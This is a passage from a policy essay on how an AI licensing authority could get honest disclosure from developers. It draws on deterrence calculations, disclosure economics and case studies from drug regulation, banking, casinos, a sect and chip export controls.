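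The table shows how the answer changes with other penalties. Each figure is the chance of detection below which lying pays.

| What happens to a developer caught lying | If truth means refusal | If truth earns a licence worth 70% of V |
|---|---|---|
| Loses the licence at once; no fine | 100% | 30% |
| Loses the licence at once; $1 billion fine | 91% | 27% |
| Loses the licence at once; $10 billion fine | 50% | 15% |
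| Loses the licence after earning half its value; $1 billion fine | Lying always pays | 50% |

Where honest applicants can get a conditional licence, the threat of losing it is the main deterrent to lying, and a $1 billion fine adds little. That threat depends on the authority being willing to revoke the licence. If a caught liar could pay the fine and keep the $7 billion conditional licence, lying would be more profitable than honesty at any detection rate below 75 per cent. Slow detection also seriously weakens deterrence. A developer that would otherwise get nothing can earn $5 billion before the authority catches it, pay the fine and still gain $4 billion.

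A company with other licences may have more to lose by lying. If it would also forfeit two more licences worth $10 billion each, lying to avoid a refusal would be profitable only if the chance of being caught were below about 32 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for a start-up with a single product. But officials may hesitate to close down a large company over one false answer, and if the company expects this, the threat will deter it less.

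This calculation leaves out conscience, loyalty and fear, and it assumes that the developer knows q, which nobody does for a licensing regime that doesn't yet exist. Even so, it suggests that an authority should usually try to reduce what applicants lose by telling the truth before it raises the fine. Amnesties and lighter penalties for self-reporting work partly this way. An authority can't do this for developers whose aims no authority could accept, so it can only rely on detection and punishment for them.

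### Asking a question that a liar will answer falsely

A question about aims can be useful even if every applicant gives a benign answer, because a false answer may have consequences years later. American visa forms ask applicants whether they intend to engage in espionage or terrorism. Officials presumably expect most spies to say no, but a spy who does so has lied to get the visa, and the government can use the lie against him without having to prove that he stole any secrets. Grossman refers to a milder example from company law, takeover offers in which the bidder has to state why it is buying the shares.

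*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most economic theories of communication at one of two extremes. In one, people can withhold facts but cannot lie, and in the other they can lie without penalty. If applicants are liable for false statements, asking them about their aims falls somewhere between the two. The authority still can't check an answer when the applicant gives it, but an applicant who lies risks being held liable.

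Suppose a developer states on its application that it has no military customers and is not seeking any. Two years later a journalist reveals that it has supplied a foreign army, and emails from before the application show its executives discussing the deal. Because the form asked about military customers, prosecutors can use the emails to prosecute the false answer under a law such as section 1001, without having to show that the sale itself broke any law.

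The wording of the question matters a great deal. A developer's claim that it wants to "benefit humanity" is much like a claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a court is unlikely to find it false. Documents can contradict answers to questions about contracts, negotiations, investors and planned abilities. These questions also make it harder for an executive to claim later that he misunderstood.

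False-statement liability doesn't cover a developer that changes its mind. If the executives first thought of the military deal a year after getting the licence, their answer on the form was true. The authority could cover this case by licensing the system only for the stated purposes and requiring the developer to report any change. The sale would then breach the licence whatever the executives had originally intended, and the form would show what they had agreed to.

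### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell also examine how disclosure rules affect whether a firm tests its product. In their model, a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product is likely to do. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm reveals good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. If disclosure is mandatory, it must reveal whatever it learns, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms pay for the test.

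The example of the four developers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose again that half of all developers are untested and that disclosure is voluntary. An untested developer stays silent, so the authority assumes a risk of about 28 per cent and the developer pays $567 million to meet its conditions. If the developer tests, it has an equal chance of finding any of the four risks. It will pay $200 million or $400 million if it finds and discloses one of the two lower risks, and can otherwise stay silent and pay $567 million. Testing lowers its average bill to $433 million, so it should be willing to spend up to $133 million on the test.

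If disclosure is mandatory and the authority can enforce it, officials know that a developer that reports no result has not tested. They assume the average risk of 25 per cent, and the developer pays $500 million. If it tests, it will pay $200 million, $400 million, $600 million or $800 million, which also averages $500 million, so testing now saves it nothing on average. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the test is still worth something because the firm can adjust its price to the result, but it is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure.

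Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure reveals bad results, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so makes more good results public. They have consumers in mind, who benefit from learning that a product is safer than they thought. A licensing authority is likely to care more about bad results, so it gains less from voluntary disclosure. But the extra testing may still help, because a developer that privately knows of a danger may fix it, whereas one that never tested cannot.

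Regulators could require firms to test their products as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control what firms find out, but they argue that regulators know too little to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not for poisonous smoke. An AI authority could require every developer to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, but it would still depend on developers to look for dangers it hadn't thought of.

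The authority could also make it expensive not to test. If it treated every untested system as having a 40 per cent risk, an untested developer would pay $800 million, and a test would save it $300 million on average even with mandatory disclosure. This extends Milgrom's scepticism from developers that withhold what they know to developers that don't know their risk. It would be hard on small developers that couldn't afford the test, and the authority would need some idea of how bad the worst case was.

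Liability for harm has a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules become equivalent when a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. Customers expect full compensation, so they do not need to know the risk, while the firm still wants to know it to set its prices. This again assumes that the firm can pay.

All of this depends on the authority being able to find out whether a firm has run a test. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do so at least some of the time, because it can compel testimony under oath and demand documents under threat of prosecution. A licensing authority without such powers could require disclosure and still be unable to tell a developer that had run no test from one that had hidden its results.

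### How the approval standard affects research

The standard for approval also affects how much research an applicant does before applying. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model a firm that pays for research a little at a time while an evaluator, such as a drug regulator, watches the results. The firm applies for approval when the evidence looks good enough and gives up when it looks bad enough. It profits from approval even if the product is bad, so it does research only to persuade the evaluator.

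How much evidence the firm gathers depends on who controls the process. If the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops gathering evidence as soon as the evaluator would narrowly prefer approval to rejection. If the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, it will, since it values the information and doesn't pay for it. But the higher standard is more expensive to meet, so the firm gives up sooner when early results are poor.

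The evaluator does better by committing to a standard before the research begins. It then sets a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise have insisted on, so that the firm doesn't give up too early, and both sides gain. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with American drug regulation since 1962, when Congress let the FDA set standards for every stage of testing. An AI authority could similarly publish its tests and pass marks before developers start work.

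They also conclude that strict licensing is not always best for society. If research cost nothing and delay did no harm, a regulator committed to a standard would produce the best possible result, and leaving control to the firm would lead to too many harmful approvals. But when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society can do better by leaving control to the firm, because a regulator that ignores the firm's costs demands too much evidence and keeps too many good products off the market.

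This conclusion may apply only partly to frontier models. An abandoned drug usually does no more harm, but if the licence covered only public release, a developer could abandon its application and keep using the model internally. The authority might then get less safety research with almost no reduction in danger. A lower standard is also harder to justify when a single mistaken approval could be catastrophic.

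Henry and Ottaviani cite work by Carpenter and Ting (2007) on how a firm can signal what it privately knows about a product's quality by choosing when to submit it. An AI developer that applied early might be confident in its system or might have run out of money for further tests, and an authority would need to know which before drawing any conclusion.

In Henry and Ottaviani's own model, the research results are public. The firm decides when to stop the research but cannot hide what it has already found.

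## Honest disclosure: what drug companies tell the regulator and the public

American drug approval comes fairly close to Henry and Ottaviani's model, in which a firm cannot hide its research results from the regulator. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must tell the FDA about its trials before they start and hand over the results afterwards, good or bad. For many years, though, doctors and patients heard much less about failed trials than the FDA did.

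### What the FDA receives, and when

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA its animal studies, a description of how it makes the drug, and the protocol, or written plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

The company sends in the protocols of later trials too. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) explains how this prevents a company that measured ten outcomes from picking the best one afterwards and presenting it as the purpose of the trial. The protocol must state exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data, including the primary outcome, which is the measure that will decide whether the trial succeeded. For an antidepressant, this is usually the change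 in patients' scores on a standard scale of symptoms. When the company applies to sell the drug, it has to report the result on that measure and supply the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check its analysis.

The law requires the application to include full reports of the studies made to show "whether or not" the drug is safe and effective, so the company has to report failed trials too. The FDA may also inspect the factory and some of the clinics that ran the trials. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) describes inspectors spending several days at a clinic, checking that patients gave consent and sometimes comparing hospital notes with the data researchers sent the company. The FDA then approves the drug or tells the company what is wrong with the application.

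After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects and notify the FDA of changes in how it makes the drug. The FDA can withdraw approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or if the application contained a false statement of material fact.

Congress built most of this system in two steps. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine that its maker had prepared with a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety. A 1938 law then required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application normally took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so the FDA's power was closer to blocking drugs than to licensing them. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for experimental use. The firm that hoped to sell thalidomide in America supplied the drug, a sedative that caused severe birth defects,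 to more than a thousand doctors while the FDA was still asking for more data.

The thalidomide disaster led to a 1962 law that required every new drug to have the FDA's explicit approval and evidence from well-controlled trials that it worked. The law also gave the FDA authority over testing on people, so the agency now learns of a trial before anyone knows the result.

### What happened to the failed trials

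Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to find out what companies had left out of the medical journals. They looked for a published article on each of the 74 trials in the files for 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials, or 51 per cent, to be positive. The journals had published 51 of the trials, of which 48, or 94 per cent, appeared positive.

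Most of the difference came from the 36 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable. Journals reported only three of them accurately. Another 22 did not appear, and 11 appeared as successes. Those 11 articles each highlighted a favourable result that was not the primary outcome in the protocol, and nine left out the primary outcome altogether.

This made the drugs look more effective than they were. Researchers express the benefit of a drug over a placebo (a dummy pill) as an effect size, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32 per cent. For individual drugs the increase ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. All 12 drugs did beat a placebo, but by less than the journals reported.

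Turner, Cipriani and colleagues published a follow-up in 2022 with the same main title, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. It covered four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The table compares the two groups.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
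| Other trials published accurately | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Other trials published as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials not published | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Reporting had improved, though it is hard to say by how much from only four drugs. The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05, or to about zero when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. Journals accurately reported every trial of the two newest drugs. Five of the six missing trials were of one drug, vilazodone.

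Public registration may be one reason for the improvement. The follow-up lists a public registry number for 22 of its 30 trials, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. None of the six unpublished trials has a number. Those six may be older, from before companies routinely registered trials publicly, so this doesn't prove that registration made the difference. But it is what one would expect if companies find it harder to withhold a trial's results when outsiders know the trial exists.

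Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials that sponsors had registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register many trials and post basic results. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped too. The government was lax in enforcing the 2007 law, and by the time of the follow-up it had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

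### Why companies told the FDA more

Both studies measure how well the drugs worked, but the pattern probably extends to harm. The same group had earlier found that articles on the older antidepressants often described serious side effects incompletely and did not always match the FDA's information.

Journals may share some of the blame, since they may have rejected articles about failed trials. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often that happened. Still, the same companies that gave the FDA results for all 104 trials let many of the failures go unpublished or appear as successes.

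The FDA already knew that the trials existed, so if a company had left one out of its application, officials could have asked for it and refused approval until they got it. Doctors had no list of trials, and couldn't tell whether a trial had never taken place or the company had withheld its results. The same doubt stops unravelling in Dye's model.

The companies also lost fairly little by being honest with the FDA. For drugs like these, the agency generally wanted two convincing trials, and it didn't refuse a drug merely because other trials had failed. All 16 antidepressants won approval, although nearly half of their trials had not succeeded. But publishing a failed trial in a journal might have reduced sales. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which applicants have less reason to lie if they can tell the truth and still get a licence.

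Both studies cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they don't show what companies do when telling the truth would lead the agency to reject a drug. Both also treat the FDA's files as a complete and honest record. That is reasonable for trials the agency knew about in advance, but the method could not detect invented data or a foreign trial that a company had never mentioned.

Companies could also tell the FDA something without the public learning of it. For eight of the older drugs, Turner's team had to rely on paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. New York's RAISE Act requires confidential summaries, so officials could likewise know of dangers that the public never hears about.

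### Misconduct that stayed in the FDA's files

Seife found that the FDA itself can contribute to the problem. The agency's research-monitoring programme made 644 inspections of trial sites in the 2013 fiscal year, and about 2 per cent revealed violations serious enough to call for official action. Seife identified 57 published trials with violations of this kind. In 22 of them, the FDA had cited researchers for falsifying information or submitting false information.

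The 57 trials produced 78 journal articles, and only three of them mentioned the problems. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so there had usually been time to add a warning. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the problems.

The omissions could matter to patients. In RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the FDA inspected 16 sites and found serious violations at eight, including falsification and discarded medical records. It judged the whole study unreliable, but the article reporting the results mentioned none of this. In a trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, a Chinese site had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site's patients, the drug's apparent reduction in deaths is no longer statistically significant.

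The FDA normally excludes data from a site with violations this serious when it judges a drug, so the inspections did improve its own decisions. But it blacked out so much of the paperwork that Seife could identify only 101 of the roughly 600 trials mentioned in it. He writes in Slate (2015) that he and his students worked out some of the missing names by cross-checking trial databases, but could not identify the companies behind the other 500.

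In many of these cases the drug company may have been a victim too, because the researchers who falsified records were running one site among many. An AI developer that hired outside testers could likewise pass on false results in good faith, and an authority that questioned only the developer would not find out that they were false.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian drug company with more than $1 billion in annual American sales, deceived the FDA directly. It made generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines. The maker of a generic doesn't have to repeat the original trials, but it must show that its copy delivers the same amount of the drug into the bloodstream and stays stable until its expiry date.

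Eban (2013), in *Dirty medicine*, draws on more than 1,000 confidential Ranbaxy documents to describe how the company faked this evidence. Former employees told her that Ranbaxy had sometimes tested the brand-name drug in place of its own copy. It also tested small research batches and told the FDA they were the much larger batches the agency's rules required. The FDA had introduced those rules after an earlier scandal in which generic-drug companies invented data and bribed officials. The Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* adds that Ranbaxy backdated tests and submitted results for samples that didn't exist.

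Generic drug makers could make a lot of money by applying early. The first company to challenge a patent successfully got six months to sell its copy without generic competitors, at up to 80 per cent of the brand-name price. Once other generics arrived, the price fell to about 5 per cent of the brand-name price. Saving a few months on testing could decide which company won that period, and AI developers may similarly gain from releasing a model before their rivals.

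In late 2004 Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, told a committee of the board that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling the regulators. The directors gave him no support, and he resigned within two days. By then the company had a lot to lose by being honest, because admitting to one false application would have led regulators to question hundreds of others.

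The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib that December and found nothing wrong. In August 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former manager who had investigated the data for Kumar, began writing to regulators, and he later told the FDA what to look for. Inspectors went back in February 2006. The company had nearly three months' notice, and Thakur warned that its managers were using the time to produce missing documents. The inspectors still found that staff routinely threw away raw data and kept drug samples in test chambers without records of what they were. The difference between the two visits suggests that the inspectors' main problem had been not knowing where to look.

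The government was slow to penalize Ranbaxy, and the FDA granted the company six new approvals in the nine months after Thakur first made contact. In September 2008, the FDA banned imports of drugs from two of the company's plants (FDA, *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*). The following February, the FDA (2009) announced that the Paonta Sahib plant had falsified data in approved and pending applications, and stopped reviewing applications from the plant. In 2012 the government required Ranbaxy to hire outside auditors and withdraw any application that contained false data.

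A Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013, and the company paid $500 million. According to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, the company admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests in its 2006 and 2007 annual reports. The government did not allege that the drugs had harmed anyone, and it had charged no executives by the time of Eban's article.

The fine looks smaller beside Ranbaxy's sales of generic Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. The FDA had let the company keep its exclusive right to launch the first generic version, and it sold $600 million of it in six months. Not all of that was profit, and Ranbaxy had other losses, but this is close to the earlier case of a liar that earns a good part of the licence's value before the authority acts.

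### AveXis

AveXis, a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Novartis, told the FDA about false data only after getting its licence. Its gene therapy, Zolgensma, treats a severe muscle-wasting disease in young children. At $2.1 million a dose, it was the world's most expensive drug (Dyer 2019, *Novartis delayed notifying about gene therapy data manipulation until after approval*). The FDA approved it on 24 May 2019. On 28 June, AveXis told the agency that someone had manipulated data from animal tests in the application.

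The company had known about this since 14 March, ten weeks before the approval, according to an FDA memo reported by MedCity News. Novartis (2019) stressed that AveXis had come forward voluntarily. The FDA considered that too late, and its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* raised the possibility of civil or criminal penalties. But the agency kept Zolgensma on the market because the trials in children still showed that its benefits outweighed its risks.

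The false data therefore might not have changed the final decision, though an earlier report could have delayed it. A delay would have been expensive for AveXis, and waiting until after approval to report removed that risk. An AI authority could discourage such waiting by requiring executives to confirm, on the day it grants the licence, that they know of nothing that makes the application untrue.

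Some companies have also withheld information about new dangers after a drug was approved. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to several offences, including failing to report certain safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA.

### What an AI authority could copy

Advance registration seems to have done the most to ensure that the FDA sees failed drug trials, but it would be easier to evade in AI. A drug trial takes months or years and needs patients and clinics, so a company can't easily run one in secret before registering it. An AI developer could spend an afternoon privately testing whether its model would help someone make biological weapons. If the model did badly, the developer could train it to refuse those particular questions and then register the test as if it had never been run. The authority could respond by writing its own questions and keeping them secret. It could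 also demand the logs of every test on the model, so that hiding an earlier test would mean deleting records that several employees knew about.

Raw data might be more useful in AI than in medicine. FDA statisticians can recalculate a company's results, but they can't quickly repeat the trial. An AI authority with access to the model could repeat many of the developer's tests within days. That would make it riskier for developers to submit invented results like Ranbaxy's.

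The authority would lack an agreed way to run the test. In a standard drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo and compare the two groups on an outcome chosen in advance. AI testers have no comparable standard for showing that a model is safe, so a developer could register a weak test, follow it exactly and truthfully report a pass.

AI products also change more than drugs do. A tablet should have the same composition as the one in the trial, and Ranbaxy's fraud partly involved selling drugs that differed from those it had tested. An authority could compare digital fingerprints to check fairly easily that a developer had released the same model file it tested. But the developer might change the model's instructions, filters or connected software the next day.

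The risk of losing other licences might not stop a large AI developer from lying to the authority. Drug companies face the same risk, and Ranbaxy lied with hundreds of products at stake. It apparently expected to get away with it, as it did for several years.

The power to withdraw a licence is also limited in practice, because taking a drug off the market can hurt the patients who rely on it. In 2006 an FDA official told Thakur that the agency was under heavy pressure to approve another Ranbaxy drug. Businesses and hospitals that depended on an AI model might put similar pressure on an AI authority. If the developer had published the model's weights, withdrawal would come too late, because anyone could keep a copy.

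Drug approval offers much less guidance on aims. The FDA asks what condition a drug is meant to treat, but it can judge whether the drug works without knowing much about the company's plans. GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 guilty plea also covered its promotion of Paxil, one of the antidepressants in Turner's first study, for children and teenagers, a use the FDA had never approved. Trial data on how well Paxil worked in adults could not show whom the sales staff would later try to sell it to.

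## Concealed aims and owners: banks, casinos, a religious sect and chip buyers

Some licences depend less on a product than on who the applicant is and what it intends to do. A bank regulator wants to know who really owns the bank, and an export official where a shipment of computers will end up. Neither can learn this from a test, so both rely heavily on what the applicant tells them.

### BCCI and its rich investors

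Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. It grew to about $20 billion in assets and operated in 69 countries. Its parent company was in Luxembourg, its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers in London, so no regulator oversaw the whole group.

American officials distrusted this structure. *The Regulators*, part of a US Senate report on the scandal, describes how John Heimann, then New York's banking regulator, looked into a bid for a local bank by a young man with little money of his own. Heimann found that BCCI was behind the bid and stopped the purchase. BCCI then tried to buy another bank through a second nominee and failed again.

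BCCI's next nominees were much richer. In late 1977 and early 1978 it bought almost 20 per cent of Financial General, a banking group based in Washington, in the names of four Middle Eastern clients who each held slightly less than 5 per cent. The Federal Reserve (1991) quoted a telex to Abedi in which the BCCI officer handling the purchases wrote of an "intention to acquire control". He added that BCCI's name must not appear as the financier of most of the investors.

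Three of the clients and some other investors then formed a company, CCAH, to buy the rest of Financial General. The purchase required the Federal Reserve's approval. *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, by Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, gives the officials' account. The Federal Reserve asked whether BCCI owned any of CCAH or was lending the investors money to buy it. CCAH answered no to both in its application. At a hearing in April 1981, its largest shareholder, Kamal Adham, said that none of the investors would agree to be "a cover for somebody else". Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary who was CCAH's lawyer, said that BCCI had no function of any kind in the deal.

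The officials tried to check this by collecting financial statements from the investors and letters from the largest investor's banks. They also asked the CIA and the State and Commerce Departments for any damaging information, and none of the three reported any. The documents showed that the investors could afford the bank, but not whose money they were using. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase in August 1981, and CCAH completed it the following April and renamed the group First American.

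BCCI had lent its nominees the money, under side agreements that they would never have to repay it. BCCI could sell the shares and keep the profit, while the nominees received fees and a promise that BCCI would cover any losses. BCCI owned at least a quarter of CCAH in 1982 and about 60 per cent by 1991. Senior managers kept the papers outside the United States, some of them in their private offices.

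*The Regulators* argues that the Federal Reserve had grounds to refuse the application even without those papers. The shareholders gave contradictory accounts of how they had come to invest. Officials asked the CIA about the shareholders but not about BCCI, because BCCI was not formally a party to the application. They also let BCCI remain the investors' adviser, which gave BCCI an innocent explanation for almost any dealings with CCAH. Corrigan and colleagues reply that the law required the Federal Reserve to have evidence, not just suspicion, before refusing an application. The Senate report concedes that nobody outside the conspiracy could have obtained proof of the nominee agreements at the time.

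BCCI kept its ownership of First American secret for more than nine years after the approval, although several people came close to exposing it. The CIA told the Treasury about it in 1985 and 1986, but the Treasury did not tell the Federal Reserve. In 1988 a BCCI employee also revealed it to an undercover agent investigating the bank for money laundering. When the Federal Reserve heard of this, its examiners questioned First American's managers, who denied that BCCI was the owner, and the review found nothing wrong. *The BCCI Affair*, the Senate report's summary, adds that a January 1990 plea bargain over the money laundering discouraged BCCI's officials from telling what they knew.

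The breakthrough came in October 1990, when the office of Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, told the Federal Reserve that BCCI's auditors had written a report about loans secured on CCAH's shares. A Federal Reserve official read the report in London that December and found more than $1 billion of such loans. The Federal Reserve imposed a $200 million penalty on BCCI in July 1991, a few weeks after regulators in several countries had seized the bank. Prosecutors charged Clifford and his law partner, Robert Altman, who both said that BCCI had deceived them too. A jury acquitted Altman in 1993, and Clifford was too ill to stand trial.

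*The Foreign Bank Supervision Act of 1991*, by Gail, Norton and O'Neal, describes a law Congress passed that year that greatly increased federal scrutiny of foreign banks. Foreign banks now need federal approval to open American offices, and officials consider whether a regulator in the bank's home country supervises the whole group. Officials can check this much more easily than they can check whether a rich man's shares are his own. BCCI would have failed such a test if it had applied in its own name, but it bought First American in other people's names.

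### An owner who may not have known

Nevada has long investigated the backgrounds and funding of people who want to own casinos. In 1974 it licensed Allen Glick, a young property developer with no criminal record, to own the Stardust and another Las Vegas casino. He bought them openly with a loan of more than $60 million from a trade union's pension fund. But organised-crime bosses in several Midwestern cities had influence over the fund and had helped him get the loan. They expected a share of the takings in return, and collected it by skimming, which means removing cash before the casino recorded it.

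Glick later testified that he learned of the bosses' claims only after he had bought the casinos. Frank Rosenthal, a gambling expert on his staff, told him then that he had to follow Rosenthal's orders. If Glick's account is true, he had answered the state's questions honestly while acting as a front for people he didn't know about. The founder of an AI company could be in the same position if an investor's money really came from a foreign government.

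Nevada had by then widened its licensing from owners to "key employees", meaning people with significant influence over a casino, whatever their job title. Rosenthal had no such licence. In 1975 he told Business Week that Glick handled the finances but policy came from Rosenthal's office. The state made him apply for a licence and refused him in January 1976, partly because of an old case about bribing a college basketball player. He stayed at the Stardust under other titles, including entertainment director, until officials decided he needed a licence for that job too.

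Hiding who runs a casino is harder than hiding who owns it, because hundreds of employees see who gives the orders. Even so, the state and the FBI needed detective work to expose the hidden owners. State agents raided the Stardust in 1976 and found that staff were skimming from the slot machines. Two years later, FBI microphones in Kansas City recorded gangsters discussing how to make Glick, the licensed owner, sell his casinos. He sold them in 1979 and testified at the trial, which ended in 1986 with several of the bosses convicted. The state also forced out the Stardust's next licensed owners, because the skimming had continued.

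In the late 1960s Nevada began to let listed companies own casinos without requiring every shareholder to be licensed, which may have reduced gangsters' influence as much as the licensing of employees did. These companies published audited accounts and could borrow from ordinary lenders, so they had less need for the pension-fund loans that had given the gangsters their influence.

### A sect that later made nerve gas

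Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara, applied to the Tokyo government in March 1989 to become a religious corporation. This status was not quite a licence, because the sect could worship without it, but it brought tax advantages and some protection from official interference. The law required little more than that the sect be a genuine religious body with proper rules. Officials hesitated because parents had complained that the sect was cutting their children off from them. Sect members protested at government offices, and the officials granted the status in August.

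They did not know that, a month before the application, members had killed a follower who wanted to leave. That November, members also murdered a lawyer acting for the families, along with his wife and baby son. But the sect seems to have begun its weapons programme only in 1990, after all its candidates lost in a parliamentary election. If an official had asked in 1989 whether it planned to make chemical weapons, the sect might truthfully have answered no.

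The sect set up companies to buy the chemicals and equipment it needed. Many of the chemicals had ordinary industrial uses, so suppliers had little reason to be suspicious. Members released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than 20 people in all. Neighbours had complained of fumes near the sect's compound in the summer of 1994, and police had found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there, but the police didn't search the compound until two days after the subway attack.

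A court ordered Aum's religious corporation dissolved in October 1995. Parliament then amended the law to make religious corporations file lists of their officers and property every year, and to let officials question a corporation they suspected of serious wrongdoing. Annual filing gives officials more chances to notice that a group has changed, but it might not have exposed Aum's purchases, because the sect made them through companies in other names.

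### Megaspeed's chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Selling to buyers in South-East Asia has been easier, but sellers have had to rely partly on those buyers to say who would use the chips and where. Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, bought large numbers of the chips from Nvidia, the leading maker. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

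Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules. The American government confirmed in November 2026 that it had opened a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Singapore began its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about purchases of servers, the computers that hold the chips. The buyers had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police want to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* reports that Singapore repeatedly asked the United States for help getting information from Supermicro, the American supplier, but received little.

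The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had made inaccurate declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. But they warned her for giving them inaccurate information that played down her role in the company.

Megaspeed's ultimate ownership is also unclear. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, says that some of the company's beneficial owners may have ties to China. It puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 at $4.6 billion.

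A Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money in 2024, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business as security for the loan. Companies often borrow on such terms, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. But a lender with that much security may be able to take over the business if the borrower defaults, so an authority that asked only about shareholders could miss a lender with considerable power over the company.

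The authorities and Nvidia have acted slowly. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but large shipments of Nvidia chips reportedly kept reaching Speedmatrix for another eight months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. The department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American goods, and officials normally refuse to grant one.

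Other new rules depend less on what buyers say. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries. Nvidia will also make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Officials can check a chip's location more than once, unlike a buyer's intentions.

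### What happens when officials ask about aims

An authority that refuses everyone who admits to an unacceptable aim will be left with sincere applicants and liars, whose forms look the same.

Suppose that 100 companies apply for a licence and 20 of them have aims the authority would not accept. Half of the 20 admit it when asked, and the authority refuses them. It then grants 90 licences, 10 of them to companies with unacceptable aims. Asking does some good, because it lowers the proportion of licensees with such aims from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

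The next group of applicants will know which answer leads to refusal. If only two of the 20 with bad aims tell the truth, the authority will license 18 such companies among 98, or about 18 per cent. It will also know less than if it had asked the question without refusing anyone, because it could then have watched the 10 companies that admitted their aims. The bad applicants who get licensed are those most willing to lie, so their later reports deserve less trust than an average company's.

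BCCI's behaviour fits this account fairly well. The Federal Reserve concluded that BCCI used nominees because it had been told that it could not get approval to buy an American bank. The legal advice the Federal Reserve cites dates from the 1980s, after BCCI had bought its first shares in Financial General, so it cannot explain those purchases, though Heimann's earlier refusals might. He had spotted a nominee who was obviously too poor to buy a bank, and the next nominees were rich enough to pass a financial check. BCCI may or may not have chosen them for that reason, but an applicant can learn from a refusal what to hide next time.

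An authority still should not license every applicant who is honest about a bad aim. Japan could hardly have supervised an openly declared nerve-gas programme, and a government that wanted nuclear weapons would not have told inspectors, as Iraq's undeclared programme later showed. When an authority cannot accept an aim on any conditions, asking about it will mostly catch careless applicants and create liability for false statements. If it could accept the aim with safeguards, refusing everyone who admits to it may deprive the authority of its best source of information.

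### Whether nominees leave traces

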